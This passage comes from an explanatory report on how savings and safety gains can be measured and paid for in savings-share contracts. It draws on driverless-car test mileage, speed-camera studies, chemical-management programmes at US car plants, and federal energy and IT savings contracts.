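| The cars do no worse, assuming a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
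| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars do better, if they are in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row is the closest to a savings-share contract, which pays for an improvement. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the cars' rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

miles = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

Testing at 95% confidence limits the chance of crediting an improvement that doesn't exist to 5%, and 80% power limits the chance of missing a real one to 20%. The required test distance grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. If the testers stopped after 5 billion miles, they would miss a real 20% improvement half the time.

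Human drivers would have about 124 fatalities over 11 billion miles. The same formula applies to the client whose provider lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million incident from 20% to 16%. At one incident every five years, the client would need about 600 years to reach 124 expected incidents.

These figures apply to testing before release. Evidence accumulates much faster once a product is in wide use. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. By 2020 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles, enough for a clean record to provide some evidence about injuries but not deaths. Deployed fleets have since built up their own crash records.

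*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalculates Kalra and Paddock's mileage for engineers who already know something about the car. Suppose they are 90% confident that it is 100 times as safe as a human driver, and assume the worst otherwise, that it is slightly more dangerous than one. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes only 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers start with 10% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1 against, and the car needs 476 million miles.

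The same method, applied to the 60 clean system-years, gives either 15 years or 104, depending on the starting confidence. Engineers who only want to know the truth can disagree in good faith about what the starting confidence should be, but in a contract the payment would depend more on whose figure was adopted than on anything that happened afterwards.

Software updates increase the amount of data needed. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has passed its test after 69 million miles and the manufacturer then changes the software. If the engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million clean miles. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months would struggle to collect enough data on rare incidents for any one version.

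### Contracts signed after a bad year

All these calculations treat the old rate as known, but the parties have to estimate it from the client's record. Clients are more likely to look for help just after a bad period.

If 100 identical sites each average four incidents a year, about 11 of them will have seven or more in any given year by chance, and those 11 will average 7.8. If a provider signs contracts with them and does nothing, their average will probably return to four the next year. This apparent improvement of 48% looks almost exactly like the effect of a measure that halves incidents, but it is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

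*Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) compared accidents within 500 metres of 62 British speed cameras for up to three years before and after installation. Authorities tend to put cameras where there have been many accidents.

| | Fatal and serious accidents | All injury accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −34% | −26% |
| Regression to the mean | −18 points | −5 points |
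| National trend | −5 points | +4 points |
| Effect of the cameras | −11 points | −25 points |

A provider paid for the whole fall in fatal and serious accidents would have earned three times what it deserved. Even the 11 points are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. The data included only 211 fatal and serious accidents, compared with 1,305 injury accidents of all kinds, for which the effect was clear. About 5 of the 25 points came from drivers choosing other roads, so some of those accidents may have happened there instead.

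To correct for regression, Mountain and colleagues replaced each site's own record with a weighted average of that record and the number expected at similar sites. It is hard to decide which sites are similar. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reports a later analysis of 216 urban sites, where this correction cut the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions from 52% to 18% for mobile cameras and from 39% to 24% for fixed ones. Allsop thought the correction was probably too large, because engineers and police officers had picked the sites partly for their history of speeding accidents, so the sites may really have been more dangerous than others with the same traffic.

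Two competent statisticians could therefore disagree by a large factor about what a client owes. The parties can avoid part of the dispute by leaving the bad year that prompted the contract out of the baseline. EVO's advice to end the baseline period just before the project starts suits energy bills, but for incidents it can mean that the baseline includes that year's bad luck. Allsop found that at camera sites in several areas, the count of deaths and serious injuries or collisions rose from 757 in the three years before the baseline period to 910 during it, although the national numbers were falling. Some public bodies have made no correction. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual figures for more than 400 camera sites had not allowed for trend or regression to the mean.

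### Uncertain baselines and very large losses

Even without a bad year, a short record gives a poor estimate. A client that has had 12 incidents in three years will estimate its baseline at four a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 7.0. An effective measure would reduce incidents to about the bottom of that range. Among clients with rarer incidents, averaging 0.1 a year, 37% will have none in ten years, and their records would give a baseline of zero.

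A longer record helps only if the underlying rate stays the same. Kalra and Paddock report that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. At that pace, a rate falls by a fifth in nine years without any help from the provider. They add that many crashes and injuries go unreported, so their calculations, which treat the human rate as known, understate the miles needed.

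The cost of incidents can vary even more than their number. Suppose that 99% of incidents cost $100,000 and 1% cost $100 million, so the average is $1.1 million. A client with four incidents a year will have 20 in five years, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is a large one. The average cost in its records would then be $100,000, an eleventh of the true average. If one of the 20 is large, the recorded average is $5.1 million. The provider's calculated savings could therefore differ fiftyfold for the same work. In the most extreme distributions, the recorded average never converges, however many incidents the parties observe.

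A fixed payment for each incident avoided, like the fixed penalty described earlier, would remove this noise. But the provider would earn as much for preventing a $100,000 incident as for preventing a $100 million one, so it would concentrate on whichever kind is cheaper to prevent.

### Pooling many sites

A provider that serves many sites can combine their records. If each site has 0.1 incidents a year, 360 sites produce as much evidence in one year as a single site would in 360 years. The combined count can show that the measure works on average, but not at which sites, so it is better suited to a single contract for all the sites than to 360 separate contracts.

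Pooling assumes that incidents at different sites are independent. That is reasonable for workers slipping on wet floors in different factories, but much less reasonable for companies that run the same AI model. Suppose each of 60 systems has a 5% chance of an incident each year. If the incidents are independent, the chance that all 60 have a clean year is about 5%, so a clean year is good evidence that the true rate is lower than 5%. If instead every incident comes from one flaw that would affect all 60 systems at once, the chance is 95%, and the clean year is no stronger evidence than a clean year at one system. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between sites, 60 sites provide only about as much information on the average rate as nine independent ones.

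Even frequent errors can provide little evidence if they occur in batches. If each faulty update produces 100 errors, then 2,000 errors represent only 20 independent events. A contract that pays when the count falls to 1,800 or fewer would pay for a useless measure 38% of the time and fail to pay for an effective one 26% of the time.

### Comparison groups and randomised roll-out

If incidents fall by 10% at sites without the measure and by 40% at the provider's sites, the client can subtract the shared trend. This assumes the two groups would have changed in the same way without the measure, and that the measure doesn't affect the comparison sites. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* warns that publicity and warning signs can make drivers more careful at junctions without cameras. The cameras would then look less effective than they are.

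The choice of method can also change the estimate. In *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) found that earlier estimates of the cameras' effect ranged from no reduction to a 55% reduction, partly because the studies covered different places and partly because they used different methods. Their own estimate for England was a 15% reduction. They matched roads with cameras to similar roads without them and modelled both how authorities chose the sites and what causes collisions. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the researchers measured everything that influenced both the choice of site and the number of collisions.

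A client that plans to introduce the measure everywhere can draw lots to decide which sites get it first. Regression to the mean and outside trends then affect the early and late sites equally on average, so nobody has to agree on a baseline from past years. However, the client has to leave some sites unprotected for a while and prevent the measure from spreading to them.

Random selection doesn't make incidents more frequent, and comparing two uncertain rates takes more data than comparing one with a known baseline. To detect a halving from 0.1 incidents a year per site, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each, the client would need roughly 1,200 site-years, half of them without the measure, instead of the 360 needed with a known baseline. For sites that average four incidents a year, one year of data from 16 sites with the measure and 16 without would be enough.

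### Counting near misses instead

Near misses and minor incidents are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. Bishop (2016), a reliability engineer replying to the RAND study in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year could show that their crash rate was no worse than that of human drivers. He reasoned that driverless cars would still have seat belts and air bags, which stop most crashes from killing anyone.

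The argument holds only if crashes lead to deaths as often as before. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. If self-driving cars avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at high speed, they could have fewer crashes and more deaths. The same could happen with an AI system if the provider's filter removed common mistakes but not rare, dangerous ones.

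The parties could check whether sites with more near misses go on to have more serious incidents, but they would need many serious incidents to do so. Investigations of serious incidents are a poor substitute. They usually turn up near misses that look like warnings, but investigators seldom look as hard at the sites where nothing went wrong, which may have had just as many. Staff can also leave near misses unreported, just as they can accidents.

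## Case studies of chemical supply programmes in factories

A client can avoid much of this statistical work if its payments don't depend on an estimate of the savings. From the mid-1980s, several American vehicle and engine plants stopped buying chemicals by the pound and paid suppliers a set fee to keep their paint shops and machines running. Chemical use and waste fell sharply at some of them. The programmes also made the plants safer in some ways, although nobody quantified the improvement.

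### How a supplier profits from waste

A supplier that charges by volume earns more when its customer spills, over-applies or throws away chemicals. It may know how to reduce the waste, but advising the customer would reduce its sales. Corbett and DeCroix modelled this conflict, and Ford's assembly plant in Chicago ran into it in the late 1980s. The plant was having trouble treating waste water from its paint booths. This water needs chemicals to make stray paint less sticky, and their supplier blamed the painting operation and recommended buying more of them. According to Bierma and Waterstraat, this made the problem worse.

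Ownership usually passes to the customer at the loading dock, which adds to the conflict because the supplier has often been paid long before anyone finds out how well the chemical works. Bierma and Waterstraat rank four ways of buying chemicals by their value to the customer, from lowest to highest.

| Arrangement | What the client pays for | What happens to the supplier if the client uses less |
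|---|---|---|
| Price per pound | Chemicals | It loses sales |
| Price per pound plus services | Chemicals, at slightly higher prices that also cover services | It loses sales |
| Management fee | Chemicals by volume, plus a separate fee for services | It loses sales but keeps the fee |
| Fixed fee ("Shared Savings") | Chemical performance, at a set sum per month or per unit of production | It keeps the fee and spends less on chemicals |

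The OECD's *Economic Features of Chemical Leasing* (2017) reviews research on contracts of the last type, which Europeans often call chemical leasing. It gives the example of a manufacturer that silver-plates 20 trumpets a day, using four litres of solution at €50 a litre. A supplier that charges by the litre takes in €200 a day and would lose half of that if the manufacturer halved its use. If the supplier instead does the plating for €25 a trumpet, and each trumpet costs it €15, including waste water, it makes a profit of €200 a day. If it then halves its use of solution and water, its profit rises to €350.

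The example also shows why a client might hesitate. The manufacturer used to pay €300 a day (€200 for the solution and €100 for waste water) and now pays €500. It gains only if the supplier shares enough of the savings or if storing, moving and managing the solution had been costing it more than €200 a day.

### The hidden costs of chemicals

Bierma and Waterstraat argue that the costs of using chemicals, beyond the purchase price, are usually large. They divide these costs into logistics (such as ordering and storage), compliance (including waste treatment, insurance and liability) and application (such as worn tools, lost production and defective products). They cite a car maker's estimate that these costs come to five to seven times the purchase price, which would make the purchase price only about a seventh of the total. The OECD reports a similar range of five to ten times, citing the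 researchers Stoughton and Votta.

These ratios are rough. Bierma and Waterstraat do not name the car maker or explain how it made its estimate. Cutting these costs also would not always produce hard savings because, as the OECD points out, staff who look after chemicals alongside other duties still draw their salaries after a supplier takes over the work.

To pay a supplier a percentage of all these savings, the parties would have to put a figure on each one, including the savings from preventing accidents. In the fixed-fee programmes, they avoided this by basing the fee on past spending on chemicals. The supplier also took over much of the work that caused hidden costs, such as managing stocks, testing and record-keeping.

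### Terms and results at five plants

Bierma and Waterstraat's 1997 report covers four plants, and their report to the Environmental Protection Agency adds the General Motors locomotive engine plant at LaGrange.

| Plant | Supplier | Main basis of the fee | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, Belvidere, Illinois | PPG | Per painted car that passes inspection | Over $1 million saved in the first year |
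| Ford, Chicago, Illinois | PPG/Chemfil | Per vehicle | Solvent emissions down 57% in 18 months |
| GM, Janesville, Wisconsin | BetzDearborn | Per vehicle, or per unit of steam or treated water | Chemical costs per vehicle down 8% since 1993 |
| GM, LaGrange, Illinois | D.A. Stuart | Per month | Coolant use down over 60% |
| Navistar, Melrose Park, Illinois | Castrol | Per month | Coolant use down over 50%, coolant waste down over 90% |

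At Belvidere, PPG earned its fee only when a car left the paint shop with an acceptable finish, so it could profit from thin or cheap paint only if the inspectors missed it. PPG's on-site manager rearranged the electrodes that apply the anti-corrosion coating so that less went on parts of the body that didn't need it. The programme began in 1989 with two smaller systems and covered all the painting by 1992. The $1 million saving seems to date from the first year of the expanded programme.

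Ford's 57% reduction is harder to credit to the supplier. The plant was in an area with high ozone levels and had severe restrictions on its solvent emissions, so it would have faced pressure to cut them under any contract. Ford also paid for changes that let it paint cars of the same colour one after another, so workers had to flush the spray equipment with solvent only once every three or four cars, instead of after almost every one. Ford's environmental engineer gave PPG/Chemfil some credit for this, and Ford let the supplier keep the gain by leaving its fee unchanged. Under a savings-share contract, the two companies would have had to decide how much of the reduction each had caused.

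Janesville's 8% reduction is modest, but it includes the extra fees GM paid BetzDearborn for additional services. GM kept the plant's financial data confidential, but Bierma and Waterstraat report that more than half of the total savings came from reducing hidden costs. For example, BetzDearborn cut the time needed to clean out paint sludge by 80% and arranged for a laundry to wash the robots' cotton covers, which the plant had been throwing away. GM's head office estimated that its programmes across the company saved more than the suppliers' fees, so that it effectively got its chemicals for free, but outsiders can't check this without published figures.

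At LaGrange, Stuart received the same fee however much coolant the plant used, so it had good reason to make the coolant last longer. It also controlled bacteria by adjusting the coolant's acidity, which removed the need for biocides.

Navistar began by paying Castrol to run one of its five central coolant systems, for a monthly fee equal to the previous year's average monthly cost less a small discount. Navistar chose the system with the worst problems, so some improvement was likely through regression to the mean, whatever Castrol did. That is a much less plausible explanation for the later results, because the programme grew to cover all five systems, and coolant waste fell by over 90% between 1989 and 1996 while production rose. Some of the causes are also known. For example, Castrol's representative tracked each machine's use of cleaning fluid and found a parts washer that overflowed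 internally every morning. Navistar's plant chemist thought the leak would otherwise probably have gone on for years.

### What the parties still had to calculate

PPG's basic fee didn't depend on savings, so Chrysler could calculate it by counting the cars that passed inspection. The programmes therefore don't test whether clients can measure savings accurately.

Chrysler and PPG needed a record of past costs to set the fee. Chrysler divided the historical cost of each chemical by the number of vehicles produced, which was difficult for paint because some colours cost more than others. PPG wrote software to collect the data, and the pricing used three years of history. For solvents, Chrysler didn't have enough good data to set a fee per car, so it paid PPG a management fee while the two companies gathered more.

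Each year Chrysler revised the fee it paid PPG. PPG shared the gains from any improvement until the end of the model year, when Chrysler could lower the fee to match the reduced use. PPG's Tim Gillies gave the example of cutting the cost of a process from $1 a car to 95 cents, which saves $12,500 a year at a plant that makes 250,000 cars a year. The companies would split the full $12,500 if PPG found the saving at the start of the model year, but only about $1,000 if PPG found it a month before the end. After that, the whole saving would go to Chrysler. This ratchet effect should have discouraged PPG from looking for savings late in the year.

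PPG had other reasons to keep trying. Chrysler's environmental specialist said PPG knew that Chrysler did not intend to bring in a competitor. At Ford's Chicago plant, the value of PPG/Chemfil's account tripled in a few years. A supplier can afford to give up part of each saving if good work brings it more business.

The contracts also needed adjustments. Chrysler paid for its own excess use through a procedure called reconciliation, and GM and BetzDearborn could change prices every quarter if production or the cost of raw materials changed significantly. But BetzDearborn's manager at Janesville, Fritz Benton, said that new equipment made it hard to tell whether the plant was doing better than its baseline, and that the companies didn't yet have all the answers. In an energy contract, new equipment would call for a non-routine adjustment.

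Ford and GM each expected their supplier to produce calculated savings worth 5% of the contract's value, or $100,000 on a $2 million contract. GM required this every year. Ford accepted any saving that the supplier could document, and GM counted improvements that had nothing to do with chemicals. A target like this is easier to administer than a percentage share of the savings, because an error of a few thousand dollars is worth arguing about only if the supplier is close to the target.

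The companies settled some disputes without calculating anything. A GM employee drove a forklift into a container of chemicals that still belonged to BetzDearborn. GM's staff knew of an accounting error that had given BetzDearborn too much credit by about the same amount, so the two sides agreed to let one offset the other. At Navistar, Castrol paid to rework some rusty parts although nobody had established that its product was at fault. Both suppliers had a valuable relationship to protect and the sums were fairly small, so companies would be unwise to rely on the same goodwill after a $5 million incident.

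### Harley-Davidson and Henkel

Harley-Davidson's contract with Henkel depended on calculated savings. According to GAO, Henkel committed to a cumulative saving of 68% over five years, compared with what Harley had been spending on the products and services Henkel took over, and had to meet that commitment before receiving a share.

If "cumulative" means the sum of each year's percentage, the commitment averages 13.6% a year. Suppose Harley had been spending $1 million a year. Henkel would have to save Harley $680,000 over the five years before receiving any share of the savings. If it saved $800,000, it would receive half of the last $120,000, or $60,000. That is 7.5% of all the savings, although the split is nominally 50/50. Henkel could accept these terms because the contract also covered at least some of its costs whether or not it saved money.

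Each month Henkel submitted its calculations to a team of managers from both companies. The team approved a saving when Henkel could document a reduction in the total cost of doing business. New products had no earlier invoices to use as a baseline, so the companies used the average of three quotations.

Some of these savings are much easier to check than others. If a gallon of oil cost $10 in 1998 and Henkel's buying power brings the price down to $8, an auditor can calculate the saving by multiplying $2 by the number of gallons. The contract also covered savings from lower machine wear, but to calculate those, the team would have to estimate how long a machine would have lasted with the old fluid. A safety measure would require the same kind of estimate, which would be harder to make.

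A clear advantage of calculating savings is that it can reward a supplier for reducing costs that the client bears. A fixed fee gave BetzDearborn no direct reason to have GM's robot covers washed, because GM paid for new ones. This is why GM planned to add gainsharing at Janesville, and one of its managers described gainsharing as the programme's real benefit for GM. Similarly, if a worker's injury costs the client money but not the supplier, a fixed fee for chemicals doesn't reward the supplier for preventing it.

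### Safety improvements that nobody counted

The suppliers nevertheless improved safety in some ways. Bierma and Waterstraat report that chemical injuries such as dermatitis declined at Navistar once Castrol controlled the strength of the fluids. At Janesville, BetzDearborn and a paint supplier introduced a non-slip coating for an area where fluids had made the floor dangerous. BetzDearborn also replaced a cleaner that workers could use only in extensive protective equipment. Ford's environmental engineer said that every product now had to have toxicology clearance, whereas ten years earlier some materials had arrived without it.

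Bierma and Waterstraat's 1997 report lists better health and safety protection among the benefits at all four plants, but doesn't give the number of injuries, spills or claims at any of them before or after the programmes began. They say smaller stocks of chemicals at Janesville reduced the risk of spills, and class this among savings that are difficult to quantify. They do report percentages for coolant, sludge, solvent emissions and defective engine parts. Harley's list of eligible savings likewise includes waste and machine wear but not accidents or liability.

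Much of the improvement in safety was probably a by-product of using fewer chemicals. A supplier on a fixed fee saves money when the plant uses less solvent, and workers then breathe in less of it. The client gets a safer plant without having to show that the programme prevented any particular illness. This works only if the hazard rises and falls with something the supplier pays for.

A fixed fee discourages a supplier from choosing a safer option that costs more. The OECD warns that suppliers may have too little incentive to replace hazardous chemicals that the law doesn't restrict, because developing substitutes takes a lot of research. The German environment agency's criteria for chemical leasing rule out switching to a more dangerous substance and require that the parties be able to monitor improvements. GM dealt with part of the problem by paying BetzDearborn separate fees for safety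 training and chemical tracking. These were typically annual fees that didn't vary with production or chemical use, so BetzDearborn had nothing to gain from skimping on training to save coolant.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

None of the case studies includes a comparison plant that kept buying chemicals by the pound. Car makers were under heavy pressure to cut costs in these years, so some of the reductions might have happened under the old contracts. Bierma and Waterstraat wrote their 1997 report to encourage manufacturers to adopt such programmes, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with the people who ran the programmes. The Environmental Protection Agency funded the research but did not review their conclusions.

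The researchers studied programmes that had survived and didn't look for ones that had collapsed, so the cases can't show how often programmes collapse. Ford's plant changed suppliers several times before settling on PPG/Chemfil, so its reported results describe the supplier it decided to keep. A plant that signs a similar contract with the first supplier it tries can expect worse results on average.

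Enthusiastic staff alone can't halve coolant use, though, and the case studies often describe the change that led to the reduction. They are convincing evidence that a supplier on a fixed fee will put real effort into selling less, but they don't show how much of each reduction the contract caused.

Later examples have similar weaknesses. The OECD describes an Austrian maker of car parts that paid a joint venture per part cleaned. Solvent use fell by 72% and energy use by half in 23 months, but the joint venture had installed a new, highly efficient machine at a different site. Payment per part gave the joint venture a good reason to choose an efficient machine, but the client could have achieved some of the same reductions by buying one itself.

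Some published figures are unreliable. According to the OECD's review, a soft-drinks bottler in Uganda saved almost $175,000 in six months by paying for lubrication and cleaning per litre of beverage, and prevented about 875,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That would be five tonnes for every dollar saved, and the plant cut its lubricant use by 44% and its water use by 5%. The financial saving may well be correct, but the emissions figure is probably too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

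### Dependence on one supplier, and plants that don't fit

A client that hands over a whole process may find it hard to change suppliers. The OECD cites research in which some companies kept the same supplier even after its mistakes had stopped production for up to three weeks. Suppliers told the researchers that dissatisfied customers could easily switch, but customers said that each application had only a few providers and that finding a new one was expensive.

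The supplier also learns things about the plant that competitors don't know, which gives it an advantage when the contract comes up for renewal. In the worst case, it could threaten to stop work in the paint shop unless the client agreed to better terms. The supplier takes a risk as well, because it invests in staff and equipment for one customer that may then cut production. The OECD suggests penalties for stoppages to protect the client and minimum volumes to protect the supplier.

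Changes in output are a problem for fixed fees. Suppose a supplier charges $4 a car and spends $2 a car on chemicals and $400,000 a year on staff at the plant. At 250,000 cars a year it makes a profit of $100,000, but if production falls by 20%, it makes nothing, however well it has done its job. With a fixed monthly fee, it would lose money if production rose far enough. The OECD's review therefore concludes that a flat fee per unit may suit only plants that make a constant volume of the same product, and that others need some form of gainsharing. Bierma and Waterstraat also thought that small manufacturers, and those whose output or product mix fluctuates, would need a modified version.

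At small plants, a supplier also can't spread the cost of its on-site staff over many sales. The OECD's review gives a rule of thumb that suppliers may offer a full programme to sites that buy at least $1 million of chemicals a year. Small firms also seldom employ anyone just to manage chemicals, so they can save less on salaries.

The programmes became common in the car industry but spread slowly elsewhere. The OECD cites an estimate that by 1998 chemical management programmes had reached 50–80% of the US automotive sector but only 5–15% of aerospace manufacturing. These figures include many programmes that didn't pay a fixed fee, so they overstate the use of the fixed-fee type that Bierma and Waterstraat recommend. In a 2009 survey of 1,484 German manufacturers, about 3% had used chemical leasing as customers. The OECD still assumed in 2017 that suppliers with comprehensive management contracts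 coated most of the world's new cars.

A programme could change even when both sides were happy with it. By 1997, after about ten years, Navistar had stopped paying Castrol a fixed fee. Coolant use had fallen so far that the old arrangement could no longer support Castrol's on-site staff, so Navistar went back to buying coolant by volume and paid a separate management fee. The companies also added a gainsharing clause for Castrol's ideas, so they would now have to calculate some of the savings.

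## Audits and field trials of government and energy savings contracts

The US government has offered savings-share contracts for both energy and computer systems. Seven federal agencies signed about 530 energy contracts between 1995 and 2014, worth roughly $12.1 billion, according to GAO's *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015). No agency signed a contract for computer systems under a law that Congress passed in 2002 and let expire in 2005. Measurement may partly explain the difference, since meters record a building's electricity use and nothing similar records what a new payroll system saves, but agencies also had reasons unrelated to measurement. Auditors have found that even metered buildings can save less than providers report.

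### Four conditions for success

Congress allowed pilot contracts for information technology in 1996 and widened the authority in the E-Government Act of 2002. A month after the act became law, GAO published a study of four commercial contracts that both sides considered successful. It found that four conditions had helped. The client and provider had agreed on a clear outcome, such as lower utility bills, and each had a financial reason to tie the provider's pay to it. They could establish a baseline and measure progress against it. The client's senior managers had committed to making the changes the provider recommended.

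Alliant/Cogenex borrowed $8 million to replace lighting, heating and cooling equipment on MIT's 100-building campus, after estimating that ten years of energy savings would cover the cost. Meter readings supplied the baseline. MIT paid $980,000 a year less than it otherwise would have.

Best Buy's profits were falling, and it didn't want to pay for advice that might not improve them. Accenture studied the business for six months before agreeing to take part of its pay from earnings growth.

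BearingPoint paid for Texas Online's new website for government services and expected to recover its investment from user fees by 2006. As of December 2002, equipment costs were $43 million and operating costs were $15 million to $20 million. The state helped by legally requiring 23 licensing bodies to use the site.

These contracts offered little guidance to a federal agency that wanted a provider to build a computer system and recover its costs from the savings. MIT was buying energy equipment, and Texas Online shared revenue instead of savings. Accenture, like Henkel at Harley-Davidson, was paid some money whether or not the client gained. GAO searched for other examples and found few outside the energy industry.

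### A law that produced no contracts

The 2002 act required a quantifiable baseline but defined savings broadly. According to the text on OpenJurist, agencies could count "savings in time or other benefits" as well as money, so soft savings qualified. This was little help to providers, who needed to be paid in money. An agency could turn saved time into money by employing fewer people, but the act barred it from keeping its share of any savings from cutting federal jobs. Agencies therefore had little to gain from job cuts, which may be the clearest hard saving in automation.

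The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, opened an office in 2003 to promote share-in-savings contracts. The office's director, Ken Buck, considered a goal of 50 contracts in three years "quite achievable", according to Route Fifty's *GSA plans new rule for share-in-savings* (2003). GSA also approved six providers in advance so agencies could sign contracts more easily. FEDweek's *GSA Hopes Share-in-Savings Contracts Will Close Agency Funding Gaps* reported that each of the six agreements was worth up to $500 million and that the candidate projects included a federal payroll system.

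By March 2005 agencies had used GSA's online screening tool for 219 analyses. They identified 15 promising projects, none of which had led to a contract when GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2005) appeared that July. Congress had asked GAO to assess how well the contracts worked. Because there were none, GAO instead interviewed officials from 11 agencies, who gave five reasons for not using the law.

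One reason was that the government hadn't finished the regulations. The act required them by September 2003, but they were still awaiting approval in July 2005, two months before the authority expired. Officials were reluctant to try an unfamiliar type of contract without regulations.

Officials also had trouble establishing baseline costs. Poor records made this harder, because an agency that doesn't know what its current system costs can't estimate what keeping it would cost next year. In its audit of the government's 2004 accounts, GAO had found that weak financial systems and incomplete documentation prevented the government from reliably measuring the full cost of some programmes.

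Many projects were too small to interest providers. GSA's office and a Defense Department council had concluded that a project needed to save at least $3 for every $1 invested. To do that within the normal five-year limit on contracts, a $10 million system would have to save $6 million a year. The Defense Commissary Agency, which runs shops for military families, twice asked providers about replacing its checkout systems. The providers expected base closures to reduce the number of shops, so they wanted a guaranteed minimum number of installations. The agency refused, and no contract followed.

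Agencies also needed money of their own, even though the provider was to pay for the system. An agency that cancelled the contract early would owe the provider a sum negotiated at the start. The act let the agency leave up to 25% of that sum or $5 million, whichever was less, unfunded. If a contract would cost $10 million to cancel, the agency had to have $7.5 million available. At most five contracts a year across the government could use this concession, far fewer than the 50 in three years that GSA hoped for.

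An agency with that much money might as well buy the system and keep all the savings. The Internal Revenue Service did so when it modernised the system that assigns taxpayer numbers to non-US citizens. It had planned a savings-share contract but instead placed a $2.8 million order under an existing contract.

The fifth reason was a lack of training. GSA offered a two-day course for $650, but only 21 federal purchasing staff had taken it by March 2005.

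The interviews don't show which of these reasons mattered most, and several could each have stopped a contract. Agencies dropped most of their ideas at screening, but the screening tool covered the whole business case, so bad baselines weren't necessarily the reason. The rules never came into force, so the government never found out how many agencies could have agreed on a baseline with a provider.

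### The cost of private finance

The authority expired on September 30, 2005, and Congress didn't renew it. In January 2006 officials agreed to withdraw the draft rules. Agencies could still share savings without the act, but the senior official who had led the White House budget office's work on it told GAO that financing new technology this way cost more than using direct appropriations from Congress. GAO recorded the objection in its follow-up to *Contract Management*, a 2003 letter that had recommended training and guidance for the contracts.

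The extra cost arises mainly because a company pays a higher interest rate than the government. Suppose a provider borrows $10 million for equipment and the agency repays it in equal annual instalments over 15 years. At 4% interest, a plausible rate for a government, each instalment is $899,000. At 7% it is $1,098,000, or 22% more, before any profit for the provider.

GAO's *Capital Financing* (2004) compared the cost of energy savings contracts with the cost of paying up front through timely and full appropriations. In six case studies the contracts cost 8% to 56% more, according to Government Executive's *Performance-based energy savings contracts may cost government* (2005). But agencies often can't get such appropriations, so for many buildings the realistic alternative to a contract was keeping the old equipment. Department of Energy officials told GAO that they preferred appropriations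 but considered the contracts a viable option when no federal money was available.

High costs alone can't explain why the technology contracts failed, because energy contracts also had high costs and survived. The legal authority for energy contracts also lapsed, on October 1, 2003, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* notes, but Congress later renewed it. GAO's *Energy Savings* (2005) counted 254 energy contracts that 20 agencies had already signed in the five fiscal years to 2003.

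Federal accounting also makes energy contracts attractive to agencies. The White House budget office counts only each year's payment in the budget, while the Congressional Budget Office counts the whole commitment when it estimates the cost of legislation. An agency that agrees to pay $1 million a year for 16 years, about the average length, can therefore show a cost of $1 million in its first year's budget. The popularity of these contracts is evidence partly that agencies trust the measurements and partly that they want new equipment without asking Congress for the full price.

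### How federal energy contracts calculate savings

Under an energy savings performance contract, a provider finances and installs equipment such as boilers or lighting, and the agency repays it from the savings on its energy bills for up to 25 years. The provider guarantees a minimum saving each year, and the agency should reduce its payment if the project falls short. The agency generally keeps any savings above the guarantee, so the provider has little reason to exceed it.

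The agencies' margin for error is small. The 530 contracts guarantee about $12.4 billion in savings for about $12.1 billion in payments, so a shortfall of 2% to 3% across all of them would eliminate the guaranteed gain. Agencies can still benefit from any surplus and from equipment that keeps working after the contract ends.

In Route Fifty's *EPA's experience*, Judy Davis, the Environmental Protection Agency's head of acquisition, called savings-share contracts the most complex type of contract. For its energy project, the agency set a baseline by choosing a date from which to collect utility and infrastructure costs, then asked competing providers to propose a percentage saving from it.

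The parties often adjust the baseline for the weather using degree-days, which measure how far and for how many days the temperature falls below a set level. Suppose an old boiler burned $100,000 of gas in a winter with 5,000 degree-days, or $20 per degree-day. The new boiler burns $72,000 of gas in a milder winter with 4,500 degree-days, and the gas price is the same. The bill has fallen by $28,000, but the old boiler would have burned only $90,000 of gas that winter, so $18,000 of the savings came from the equipment and $10,000 from the weather.

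Changes in how the agency uses a building are harder to handle. Parties often stipulate a value, meaning they agree on it in advance and use it whatever happens. For example, a provider might install 1,000 lamps that each use 50 watts less than the old ones. If the contract stipulates 3,000 hours of use a year and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the calculated saving is 150,000 kilowatt-hours, or $15,000. If the agency closes half the building for a year, the lamps save only $7,500, but the provider still reports $15,000 and the agency owes it the same payment.

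This rule is sensible because the agency decides when to turn on the lights, and a provider that lost money whenever a building closed would charge more for the risk. Energy officials told GAO that measuring a light fixture's power use every year would add cost for little benefit, since it hardly changes over time. But under a contract with stipulated values, the agency pays partly for what the equipment would save under agreed conditions, so it can end up paying for savings it never receives.

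### Guaranteed, reported and achieved savings

Four figures can describe the savings from one project. The Department of Energy's Federal Energy Management Program publishes averages for three of them in *Federal Energy Savings Performance Contract Project Performance Reports*. The table applies those averages to a project that a provider expects to save $1 million a year.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Amount |
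|---|---|---|
| Proposed savings | The provider's estimate before the work | $1,000,000 |
| Guaranteed savings | The minimum for full payment | $970,000 |
| Reported savings | The provider's annual calculation, by the method in the contract | $1,020,000 |
| Achieved savings | What the equipment really saves | Unknown |

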